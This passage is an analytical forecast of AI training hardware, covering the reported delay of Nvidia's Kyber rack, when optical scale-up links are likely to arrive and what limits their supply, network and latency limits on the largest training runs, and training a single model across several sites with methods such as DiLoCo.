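| Blackwell NVL72 | March 2024 | Around the end of 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2026 |
| Rubin NVL72 | On the roadmap by April 2025 | Between August and October 2026 | Late 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| Scale-out CPO switches | March 2025 | By July 2026 for Spectrum-X | 2027–2028 | About 2030 |
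| NVL576, eight racks | March 2026 | 2027 on the roadmap, probably later | Test volumes only | Not expected |
| Feynman NVL1152 | March 2026 | 2028 on the roadmap | 2029 or later | Estimated below |

### The Kyber delay

Nvidia's Kyber rack, designed to hold 144 Rubin Ultra packages, was due in 2027. Jensen Huang showed its backplane at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. On July 5, SemiAnalysis reported on X that the rack had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

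SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, the circuit board between Kyber's compute trays and the switch trays behind them. Every link between GPUs in the rack runs through this board. Nvidia wants to put the wiring into one part because the same connections would otherwise take more than 20,000 separate cables. The board is so large and dense that defects can occur in many places. Tom's Hardware describes an area close to a square meter and 78 layers, made by laminating three 26-layer sections. The copper lines are no more than 25 micrometers apart, and their impedance has to stay within 5% of its target to avoid distorting the high-speed signals.

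Nvidia had a fallback called NVL72x2, two Oberon racks bolted back to back and joined by copper. Nvidia scrapped it after cloud companies objected to what SemiAnalysis called its "odd design and heavy operational burden," according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. Nvidia also cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version with roughly half the performance, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*.

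SemiAnalysis expected NVL576 to be delayed too, or to ship in low volume, and did not expect a production-ready CPO switch for NVLink before Feynman. If that is right, Rubin Ultra domains in 2027 will be no larger than today's 72 packages, which limits the size of the models that fit in one domain.

Nvidia replied on July 6 that "our roadmap is intact," but did not say whether it meant the original dates or revised ones. The next day, Tu (2026) reported in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* that Nvidia denied the delay and that suppliers in Taiwan expected no change to its chip roadmap. On July 15, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said in November that the roadmap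 was "on track," but she too gave no date for Kyber.

Also in November, Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a scientific computing chip that will use the NVLink 7 interconnect and arrive in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026). Kyber's design also uses NVLink 7 switches, so the date is consistent with Kyber slipping to 2028. This is weak evidence of a delay, since Nvidia may have other reasons to release a scientific chip that late.

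Nearly all press coverage of the delay traces back to one SemiAnalysis thread, so the number of articles adds little confirmation. But the thread gave a specific cause, and Nvidia did not name a shipping date, which could have settled the matter. It seems about 80% likely that Kyber will not ship in volume before 2028.

### Discounting a roadmap

A forecaster can allow for delays like this one with a simple adjustment:

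expected date = roadmap date + probability of a slip × typical length of a slip

The probability of a slip should depend on how much of the product is new. Rubin put a new chip in an existing rack and arrived in the second half of 2026, as planned. Kyber needed a board that no one had made in volume. For a product that depends on new boards or new optics, a fair starting point is a 50–75% chance of a 12-month slip, which adds six to nine months to the roadmap date on average. These percentages are a judgment based on very few products, and a forecaster should revise them once Kyber ships.

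The adjustment gives an average, but slips tend to be all or nothing. A forecast of what developers can train in a given year should therefore cover two cases, one with the product and one without it.

### Google, AMD, Broadcom and Marvell

Google's TPU pods already use optical links, so Nvidia's delays do not hold back every optical scale-up system. Scale-up optics are already common if the term includes pluggable modules. The timing is uncertain for CPO and NPO, which could make optical links cheap and efficient enough for other accelerators. Google is also developing its own optical components, which should make it less dependent on outside suppliers.

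The Decoder lists AMD's MI500X among the chips that could benefit from Nvidia's gap. AMD has been buying external lasers and is reportedly negotiating large orders for more, partly to avoid depending on Nvidia's suppliers. Those orders show that AMD intends to use optics, but not when its systems will ship.

Broadcom is already making CPO switches in volume with the manufacturers Delta Electronics and Micas Networks. It also expects better SerDes to keep extending what copper can do, and TrendForce expects copper to dominate inside racks through at least 2028. Broadcom sells both copper and optical technology, so it has less reason than an optics startup to exaggerate copper's limits.

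Marvell has bought the optics startup Celestial AI, according to the market-report seller GII Research. Celestial expects sales to reach an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of 2028, mainly from scale-up CPO for Amazon, according to SemiAnalysis. If Amazon keeps to that schedule, its chips could use scale-up CPO before Nvidia's do. But the forecast is Celestial's own and depends largely on one customer.

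Several of the biggest buyers, named by TrendForce as Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, prefer to start with NPO because they can repair it more easily and buy it from several suppliers. One version of NPO uses VCSELs, tiny lasers that shine straight up from the surface of a chip. Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom and three other companies are developing this version, and products should appear from 2027–2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：六大廠布局 VCSEL NPO 2031年市場需求估達6.5億顆*. NPO could therefore bring optical links into scale-up domains even if CPO is late.

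### What limits the supply

黃's *CPO是什麼？* cites a TrendForce forecast that shipments of CPO and NPO optical engines will rise from 3.54 million in 2027 to 62.86 million in 2028. TrendForce expects the 2027 engines to be mostly for scale-out networks, but 49.68 million of the 2028 engines to be for scale-up links. The other 13.2 million are only 3.7 times the 2027 total, so the 18-fold increase depends on scale-up products that have yet to ship in volume.

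According to 聯合新聞網's *2027科技產業大預測／2028年CPO能否在AI晶片間高速互連放量 有三關鍵*, optical links between AI chips will arrive in volume in 2028 only if manufacturers spend 2027 qualifying their silicon-photonics production lines, shortening optical testing, and finding a faster way to align fibers with chips.

The production lines are the clearest constraint. TrendForce puts 2027's qualified supply at 82,800 photonic wafers, compared with 152,000 needed for 2028, and says a new line takes one to two years to qualify. If no more lines qualified in time, the existing ones could supply

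62.9 million × 82,800 ÷ 152,000 ≈ 34 million engines

If scale-out switches took their 13.2 million engines first, about 21 million would be left for scale-up, or 42% of the forecast. TrendForce expects optics to carry nearly 20% of scale-up bandwidth in 2028. With 42% of the engines, that share would be around 8%, assuming the forecast covers only CPO and NPO links. If it also includes Google's existing optical links, the CPO and NPO share would be lower.

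Fiber alignment is another slow step. In active alignment, a machine moves each fiber while measuring the light that passes through it. TrendForce estimates that the 2028 volume would need about 1,500 such machines, according to EconoTimes' *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028* (2026). Each machine would have to finish an engine every 12 or 13 minutes, day and night. Passive alignment, which puts the parts in place without measuring the light, could reduce the number to about 12 machines in ideal conditions. Each would then have to finish an engine every six seconds, so real factories will probably need many more.

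Yield, the share of parts that work, becomes a bigger problem when one switch contains many engines. If a switch has 32 engines and each has a 99% chance of working after assembly, all 32 will work in only 72% of switches. If each has a 99.9% chance, all 32 will work in 97% of switches. Manufacturers can reduce the waste by testing engines before attaching them, which is one reason testing time matters.

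Lasers need indium phosphide because silicon emits very little light. Supplies of indium phosphide substrates, the discs on which manufacturers build the lasers, have been tight since 2024. In March 2026 TrendForce reported that Nvidia was investing $2 billion in each of two laser makers, Lumentum and Coherent, alongside multi-year purchase agreements. Investments this large are strong evidence that Nvidia expects to need many more lasers. But the agreements give Nvidia priority, so they could leave its competitors with fewer lasers until new production lines open.

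The engines also need advanced packaging. TSMC's COUPE process stacks an electronic chip on a photonic one, using some of the same packaging capacity that AI accelerators need. According to 黃, Nvidia, Broadcom and Ayar Labs, a startup that makes optical engines, all depend mainly on COUPE. A problem at TSMC could therefore delay all three, so a forecaster should not treat their chances of success as independent. GII Research reports that GlobalFoundries has launched a rival platform, but customers that switched would have to requalify their products.

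### A date for scale-up optics

The suppliers are confident enough to have committed money, and TrendForce's forecasts largely support their view. In June, TrendForce predicted in its *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) that scale-up networks, rather than scale-out CPO switches, would drive the volume of optical links. It expects growth to accelerate most between 2028 and 2029. Many articles about CPO repeat TrendForce's numbers, so together they count as one forecast.

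DIGITIMES's *From GPU Dominance to Optical Scale-Up* puts the turning point later, in 2029–2030. It projects that the CPO market will grow 142% a year from 2026 to 2030, or 34-fold in total. TrendForce's forecast for CPO's share of modules implies 70-fold growth over the same period, even if the total number of modules doesn't grow.

Sceptics doubt that suppliers can make CPO reliable and easy enough to test and repair on their planned schedule. GII Research reports that large-scale production of Nvidia's CPO could slip to 2028–2029 for these reasons. Nvidia is also hedging by working with Cisco on a pluggable module, announced in October, with 400 Gb/s per lane and up to 12.8 Tb/s in total. The companies claim it will be about 1.3 times as power-efficient as today's 200 Gb/s-per-lane modules. If it works, customers will have less reason to accept CPO's repair problems in scale-out networks,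 and optical-engine makers will get less practice before scale-up systems need their parts.

In the estimate below, a large share means that a third of newly installed accelerators are in scale-up domains that use CPO or NPO. The estimate excludes Google's existing links.

| | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipment of a volume product | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |
| Time from first shipment to a large share | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
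| Large share of new clusters | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |

The fast case requires NPO or Feynman systems to arrive on time and new photonic production lines to qualify quickly. In the central case, a product planned for late 2028 slips by six to nine months. The slow case adds an 18-month slip and assumes that many customers keep buying copper racks. The wafer supply offers a check on the central date, since it suggests that optics will reach 8% of scale-up bandwidth in 2028. If that share then triples each year, it would be about 25% in 2029 and pass a third early in 2030.

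There is a roughly 80% chance that optical links will arrive in volume between early 2029 and mid-2032, an estimate based more on judgment than on data. If larger domains make training 1.1 times as fast, a one-year delay within that range moves a forecast for that year by only about three weeks.

On the central estimate, a third of all installed compute would have these links around mid-2031. Frontier developers would get them earlier than most. The first frontier model trained with CPO or NPO scale-up links would be out by early 2031 if developers take no longer than the 21 months between the first NVL72 shipments and GPT-6 Astra.

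## The largest training run a network allows

A developer can train a larger model by using more accelerators, but each accelerator then does a smaller share of every training step. Past some cluster size, the accelerators spend longer exchanging data than calculating. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that utilization would start to fall for runs above about 1e28 to 2e28 FLOP, and that runs much above 1e31 FLOP would be impossible. 2e28 FLOP is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run.

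### The set-up

The estimate covers a three-month run on H100s in eight-GPU servers, with an InfiniBand network between servers that carries 50 GB/s per GPU in each direction. The simplest version assumes a model of 100 layers, each with two large matrix multiplications, and batches of 4 million tokens. It also assumes the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that training makes the best use of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters and no separate experts therefore needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP.

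The limits are also too high because they assume that GPUs never fail, that every expert in an MoE model receives the same number of tokens, and that each token goes to only one expert, rather than eight as in DeepSeek-V3.

### Critical batch size

Larger batches would give each chip more work per step, but they stop being useful at some point. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate, and a larger batch makes it less noisy. Once the noise is low, more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from a 2018 study by McCandlish and colleagues:

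progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a step makes half the greatest possible progress. With a batch four times as large, it makes 80%, so the developer uses four times as much arithmetic per step for 1.6 times as much progress.

The same trade-off applies to the whole run. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives the relation as

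(steps ÷ fewest possible steps − 1) × (tokens ÷ fewest possible tokens − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Cutting the steps to 1.25 times the minimum would raise the tokens to five times the minimum.

The critical batch size grows as models improve, because it takes more text to detect the smaller errors that remain. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with 64 times the compute can use batches only twice as large.

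### Why each chip's share shrinks

Suppose a developer wants four times as much training compute in the same three months. Under the Chinchilla rule, both the parameters and the tokens double. If the batch size stays the same, the number of steps also doubles, so each step has to finish in half the time. Each step also needs twice as much arithmetic, because the model is twice as large. The cluster therefore needs four times as many chips, and each chip does half as much work per step as before.

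That work consists of multiplying a square block of parameters, w numbers on each side, by a slice of n tokens. The arithmetic grows with w² × n, but the results that must cross the network grow only with w × n. Halving w therefore halves the arithmetic a server can do for each byte it exchanges.

The network sets the smallest efficient block, and memory sets the smallest efficient slice, because the server has to read and rewrite its running total of the gradients for every slice:

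w = 2 × server FLOP/s ÷ (3 × network speed)

n = server FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory speed)

An H100 server performs 7.9e15 FLOP/s. In one direction, at 16 bits per number, its network can move 2e11 numbers per second and its memory can move 6.7e12. The smallest efficient block is therefore 26,400 numbers wide, and the smallest slice is 591 tokens.

These minimum sizes limit the number of servers. One copy of the model can use N ÷ 2w² servers. To keep all L layers busy at once, each copy needs at least 2L slices of text, so a batch can supply batch ÷ 2Ln copies. The largest efficient cluster has

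servers = (N ÷ 2w²) × (batch ÷ 2Ln)

The last step is to find the model size N for which this cluster, running at full speed for three months, performs 120N² FLOP. That size is 12.6 trillion parameters. The cluster holds 34 copies of the model, each on about 9,000 servers, for a total of 2.4 million H100s, and the run takes 1.9e28 FLOP.

A developer can go beyond this size at lower utilization. While bandwidth is the limit, utilization falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. If it falls with the fourth root, a cluster 16 times as large has half the utilization but still trains eight times as fast.

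### The latency wall

Adding chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely, because some of the work must be done in order. Each layer uses the output of the layer before it, and each batch uses the parameters updated by the previous batch. Each matrix multiplication takes at least about 9 microseconds, however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds on an A100 and added about the same amount for the network.

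A batch passes through two multiplications per layer in each direction:

100 layers × 2 × 2 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

A three-month run can therefore process at most 2.2 billion batches, or 8.7e15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters and takes 2.3e31 FLOP to train, a limit called the latency wall. Keeping every chip busy makes each batch take at least three times as long, which lowers the limit for an efficient run ninefold, to about 3e30 FLOP.

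The wall is lower for developers who train on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Llama 3.1 405B used about 39 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the largest possible model has half as many parameters, and the wall falls to about 1.2e31 FLOP. Training time has a larger effect, since both limits grow with its square. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that runs rarely exceed six months, because hardware and software become outdated.

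### How much better interconnects could help

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a fuller simulation that searches for the best way to divide each run among GPUs. They count a run as efficient if its utilization is at least 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The largest efficient run was 3e28 FLOP on the A100 but 2e28 on the newer H100, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its bandwidth.

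They then changed the H100's hardware in the simulation:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run, dense model | Largest efficient run, MoE model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers on InfiniBand | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| NVLink speed and tenfold lower latency | 5e31 | 1e32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and tenfold lower latency | 9e31 | 6e32 |

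Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better interconnects could raise the limit by at most two orders of magnitude. But their table shows a gain of more than three orders of magnitude when bandwidth and latency improve together, a combination they call perhaps unrealistically optimistic. Running every connection at NVLink speed without lowering latency raises the limit for dense models only 20-fold.

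Cost may limit training runs before the network does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 1e30 FLOP on H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### The same calculation for an NVL72

The simplified calculation treats a server as one large chip, so it can do the same for an NVL72 rack. Combining the formulas above shows how the bandwidth limit depends on the hardware, with all speeds per GPU:

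largest efficient run ∝ (GPUs per scale-up domain)² × (scale-out speed)⁴ × (memory speed)² ÷ (FLOP/s)⁴

Enlarging the domain from 8 GPUs to 72 raises the limit 81-fold. A GB300 also has twice the H100's scale-out speed, 2.5 times its 16-bit arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory speed (8 TB/s). These changes raise the limit only another 2.2-fold, because the faster arithmetic cancels most of the benefit of the faster links. In total, the limit rises about 180-fold, to 3.5e30 FLOP.

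Lower-precision arithmetic can raise or lower the limit. If the calculations and all the data use 8-bit numbers, every speed doubles and the limit rises fourfold. If only the calculations use 8 bits, the links have to supply data twice as fast, and the limit falls 16-fold. Real runs fall between these cases because developers often keep gradients and some expert traffic at 16 bits or more.

| Limit | H100 servers, 16-bit | NVL72, 16-bit | NVL72, all 8-bit | NVL72, 8-bit arithmetic and 16-bit data |
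|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, at good utilization | 2e28 FLOP | 3.5e30 | 1.4e31 | 2e29 |
| Latency, at good utilization | 3e30 | 3e30 | 3e30 | 3e30 |
| Latency wall | 2e31 | 2e31 | 2e31 | 2e31 |

The latency rows use 9 microseconds, on the assumption that this figure still holds. Epoch AI reports that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance, so large gains since 2024 seem unlikely.

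The simplified calculation probably overstates the NVL72's limit. For H100s with NVLink speed everywhere, it gives 2e30 FLOP, five times the simulated result. If it is too high by the same factor for the NVL72, the 16-bit limit would be about 7e29 FLOP. That is still 35 times the H100's limit, so Nvidia has already achieved most of the two orders of magnitude described as possible in the 2024 paper.

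This gain removes a slowdown that would otherwise have begun at around 2e28 FLOP, but it does not by itself bring any run forward. The rack-level limit is also too high to matter soon. At 40% utilization, a three-month run of 1e30 FLOP would need nearly 130 million GB300s and about 280 GW of power, more than four times what Dean expected all the world's AI data centers to need in 2027.

Optical domains would make the largest efficient training run only a little larger. Joining 576 GPUs in a domain instead of 72 raises the bandwidth limit 64-fold in theory, but latency would still limit efficient runs to about 3e30 FLOP.

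### Larger batches

Both the bandwidth limit and the latency wall grow with (batch size ÷ number of layers)², so a threefold increase in batch size raises them ninefold. Most published research since 2024 suggests that batches can grow faster than the baseline assumes. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes the standard finding as batch size growing with the square root of training tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is the fourth root of compute, rather than the sixth root the baseline assumes. The paper also finds that the critical batch size rises during training, so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them later.

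Schaipp fitted a formula to training runs with many batch sizes and compared the result with earlier work by DeepSeek and by Bergsma and colleagues. Epoch AI tested another formula, from Zhang and colleagues. The table shows each formula extended to a run of 2e28 FLOP, which would use about 260 trillion tokens, and the H100 bandwidth limit that results. The number of layers grows with model size as in the 2024 paper, and the Bergsma row assumes sequences of 4,096 tokens.

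| Formula for batch size | Batch for a 2e28 FLOP run | Largest efficient run on H100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | 27 million tokens | 5e28 FLOP |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 41 million | 1e29 |
| Schaipp | 96 million | 2e30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 105 million | 2e30 |
| DeepSeek (2024) | 710 million | 6e33 |

The fuller simulation gives 2e28 FLOP for the baseline, 3e30 for the Zhang formula and 3e33 for DeepSeek's, so the simplified results are within a factor of about 2.5 of these.

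Schaipp used different data from Zhang and colleagues but arrived at nearly the same batch size, which is good reason to think the baseline is too cautious. But the estimates extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Schaipp's main set of runs took nearly a million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Even at peak speed, those runs would total less than 4e24 FLOP. A single 2e28 FLOP run would need over 5,000 times as much.

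The fits are also unstable. When Schaipp fitted a simple curve directly to the best batch sizes, the predicted batch size for 260 trillion tokens was either about 120 million or 35 million, depending on whether the fit included the runs with the most text. That difference alone changes the largest efficient run 12-fold. Overall, a limit of 2e28 FLOP is probably 10 to 100 times too low even for H100s, but DeepSeek's formula is weak evidence for a limit as high as 1e33.

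### Wider, shallower models

Halving the number of layers would raise the limits fourfold if the model performed equally well. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on the best depth, so they took their rule from the models in the Chinchilla study, where the number of layers grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. The rule still fits at least one recent model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers. The rule gives 63 for its 37 billion active parameters.

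Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that many models are too deep. They trained 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that the best depth grows as compute to the power 0.12, and the best width as compute to the power 0.34. In one comparison, a 64-layer model had a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model. The deeper model was 7% smaller, but by a standard scaling formula the size difference accounts for only about 0.005 of that gap.

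This finding raises the limits only modestly, because the 2024 baseline already makes models much wider as they grow. In the baseline, depth grows as compute to the power 0.135, close to Fahim and Karim's 0.12. Between 3e23 and 2e28 FLOP, using 0.12 instead would remove about 15% of the layers and raise the limits 1.4-fold.

Some developers increase depth faster than either rule suggests. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) describes keeping width and depth in a fixed proportion as a common strategy, though existing theory cannot justify it. Depth then grows with the sixth root of compute, which cancels out the baseline growth in batch size. Switching to shallower models would raise the limits for these developers, but larger batches remain the more promising way to do so.

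### Lightmatter's simulation of larger domains

The 2024 model leaves out most expert traffic, which is the main reason to want larger scale-up domains. In a 2025 Lightmatter simulation, Bernadskiy and colleagues focused on that traffic, using an MoE model with 4.7 trillion parameters and 120 layers on 32,768 GPUs, each performing 8.5e15 FLOP/s. The baseline system has 144 GPU packages per domain, each with 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth. The optical system has 512 packages per domain, each with 32 Tb/s, so a domain has about eight times the total scale-up bandwidth. Both systems use 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet between domains.

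The gain depends on how finely the model divides its experts:

| Experts used per token | Total speedup | Speedup from bandwidth, with 512 packages in both systems | Remaining speedup from domain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32 | 1.6× | 1.4× | 1.1× |
| 8 of 256 | 2.7× | 1.3× | 2.1× |

If the whole 2.7-fold gain held in practice, it would equal 7.4 months of trend growth. The 1.6-fold gain would equal 3.5 months.

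Lightmatter sells the optical technology, and the paper does not check its simulation against a real training run. The larger problem is that the chosen layout suits the optical system, because each full set of experts occupies 512 GPUs, exactly one optical domain. In the baseline, the same set spans four racks, so much of the expert traffic must use Ethernet at a ninth of the speed.

A developer with 144-GPU racks could put each set of experts on 128 GPUs instead. Each GPU would then hold about 4.5 billion expert parameters, or 9 GB at two bytes each. Even with several times as much working data, the total would fit easily in a B300's 288 GB of memory. Each GPU would have four times as many expert gradients to send over Ethernet, but much of that exchange can overlap with arithmetic. The 2.1-fold gain from domain size would probably be much smaller.

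The gain from the extra bandwidth may also be less than 1.3-fold. DeepSeek's rule for sufficient bandwidth, applied to the narrowest experts in the simulation, implies that 14.4 Tb/s can support about 1.5e16 FLOP/s, well above the GPU's 8.5e15. More bandwidth would then help only with tensor traffic or with transfers that do not overlap with arithmetic.

The simulated run is also small for its cluster. With about 217 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, it needs 1.7e25 FLOP, less than GPT-4 needed, and the cluster could finish it in 17 hours at peak speed. A developer with three months would train a larger model, whose wider layers do more arithmetic for each byte they exchange. Narrower experts would do less arithmetic per byte. Those in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model are half as wide as the narrowest in the simulation, so they need twice as much bandwidth for the same arithmetic.

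Developers can also adapt a model to their network, which the simulation does not allow. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) reports a study of this at Amazon. When the researchers fixed the amount of arithmetic, the best MoE model was always the one that used the smallest share of its parameters for each token. When they fixed the hardware at four B200 servers for five days, a model that used a larger share reached a lower loss because it ran more efficiently. Their predictions of utilization were within 15% of measured values on average. A developer with slower links could therefore recover some of the lost speed by choosing a different design.

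Faster optical links between domains would further reduce the value of larger domains. In *ChipLight*, Bai, Zhu and colleagues at Peking University (2026) simulated clusters that join up to 64 compute dies in one package and use optics between packages. Clusters of small packages trained about as fast as clusters of large ones, because the optical links had narrowed the gap between link speeds inside and outside the package. The team still found large packages useful for cutting cost.

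In a forecast, a 1.1- to 1.4-fold gain from larger and faster scale-up domains is easier to defend than a 2.7-fold gain. The smaller gain equals three weeks to two and a half months of trend growth.

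## Training one model across several sites

A cluster of NVL72 racks could stay efficient in training runs far larger than any planned site can power. Epoch AI projects that the largest runs will need 4–16 GW by 2030, while its 2024 study estimated that a single campus could have 1–5 GW by then. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* cites land and power as the reasons for spreading training across distant sites.

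Splitting a training run across sites becomes hard to avoid only at several gigawatts. At about 2,175 watts per GPU, a million Blackwells would need 2.2 GW, which a large campus could supply. Companies that sell long-distance links sometimes put the limit for a single site too low. An executive at Marvell, for example, told UDN that a cluster of a million accelerators could not fit in one place.

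### What the fiber has to carry

Developers usually split a run between sites by data parallelism, with at least one full copy of the model at each site, so only gradients have to cross the scale-across network. In synchronous training, every site waits for the combined gradients before it updates its copy. Each of two sites then needs to send

bandwidth = parameters × bits per gradient ÷ time available

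Take an MoE model with 80 trillion total and 10 trillion active parameters. It trains on about 2 GW of Rubin GPUs, divided between two sites, with a combined peak of 2.2e22 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilization, a batch of 300 million tokens takes

6 × 10e12 × 3e8 ÷ (0.3 × 2.2e22) ≈ 2.7 seconds

Every expert has gradients to exchange, so the total parameters determine the traffic. At one byte per gradient, each site sends 80 TB per step:

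80 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 2.7 seconds ≈ 240 Tb/s

A fiber pair, with one fiber for each direction, carries about 30–70 Tb/s, so the sites need four to eight pairs. Overland cables can hold hundreds of pairs.

This assumes that the transfer overlaps with the arithmetic for the whole step. If the GPUs sit idle during the transfer, each step takes 5.4 seconds and utilization halves. Full overlap is difficult because the GPUs compute gradients only during the backward pass, roughly the last two thirds of the step. The table changes one assumption at a time.

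| Change to the example | Bandwidth in each direction | Fiber pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 Tb/s | 4–8 |
| Two bytes per gradient | 470 Tb/s | 7–16 |
| Four bytes per gradient | 950 Tb/s | 14–32 |
| Batch of 600 million tokens | 120 Tb/s | 2–4 |
| Batch of 100 million tokens | 710 Tb/s | 11–24 |
| Eight sites in a ring, same total compute | 210 Tb/s per link | 3–7 on each of eight links |
| Transfer takes at most 5% as long as the arithmetic | 4,700 Tb/s | About 70–160 |

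Larger batches need less bandwidth because each step takes longer. Adding sites requires more links but hardly changes the load on each one, because a ring can send half the traffic in each direction. If the new sites also add chips and the batch size stays the same, each step gets shorter and every link has to be faster.

Distance adds little delay when sites exchange data only once per training step. Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Light takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover that distance in fiber, so a round trip takes at least 0.4% of a 2.7-second step. Epoch AI calculates a delay of 110 milliseconds per exchange for an 11,000 km loop around the United States, or 4% of the step. Tensor parallelism would be impractical over such distances because a 100-layer model with four exchanges per layer would spend at least 2.2 seconds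 per step waiting for signals between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) describes a much larger hypothetical case, in which 4,800 km of fiber connects data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300–800 MW to spare. Together, the data centers would train a 72-trillion-parameter model with 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days.

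Each training step would last about five seconds. Epoch AI allows 5% of that time for the sites to exchange gradients and assumes that no arithmetic happens during the exchange. With two-byte gradients, each link would need 6,000 Tb/s, or about 120 fiber pairs. The exchange would take 0.22 seconds, including 24 milliseconds of travel time, and would add at most five days to the run.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the data centers and their racks. But the network estimate covers only the fiber and switches. At 800 Gb/s per channel, the 23 links would also need some 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed $10,000 each, these long-distance transceivers would add about $3.5 billion, which is over eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the network but less than 2% of the cost of the whole system.

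Large spending on fiber also suggests that developers take multi-site training seriously. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, though these presumably cover more than one training network.

Epoch AI's assumed batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is a weaker point in the calculation, because it extrapolates far beyond any published experiment. With batches of 110 million tokens, a step would last half a second. The travel time alone would then use up the 5% allowance, so adding fiber could not meet the target. The developer would have to overlap the exchange with arithmetic or synchronize less often.

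### Training separately and merging

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a way to synchronize less often. The name stands for distributed low-communication training, and the method repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts from the same shared model and takes its own part of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes.
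3. The sites subtract their new parameters from the shared model's parameters and average the differences.
4. A second, outer optimizer uses this average to update the shared model, and every site starts again from the result.

For M sites, the merge is

average difference = (1/M) × sum over sites of (old shared model − site's model)

new shared model = outer optimizer (old shared model, average difference)

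The outer optimizer has momentum, so it carries part of earlier updates into the next one. This works much better than simply averaging the sites' models. In the 2023 experiments, eight workers matched synchronous training with 500 times less communication.

With H = 100, average traffic in the 80 TB example falls from 240 Tb/s to 2.4 Tb/s. But the original method sends the whole model at once while the sites wait. At 2.4 Tb/s, the transfer would take 270 seconds, as long as the 100 training steps take. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo fixes this by dividing the model into fragments, which the sites synchronize at different times while training continues.

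Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program collects a fragment from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. A failed site can rejoin later. The paper's experiments merge each fragment every 24 steps. At that interval, average traffic in the 80 TB example would fall to about 10 Tb/s, well within the capacity of one fiber pair.

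The method could also reduce the time that failures waste. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, with an arbitrarily chosen failure rate of one per chip per year, a cluster split into eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue without the failed chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a blog post about the same work, compares the 88% with 27%, but that is the result for a conventional system that cannot drop failed chips. With 150,000 chips, the method raises useful time only from 88% to 98%, a gain worth 0.8 months of trend growth.

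### How much quality it costs

Researchers have tested these methods only at small scale. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of just 2–5 Gb/s. The largest run with a published token count in Google's paper trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3e22 FLOP. Grok 4 used roughly 17,000 times as much compute.

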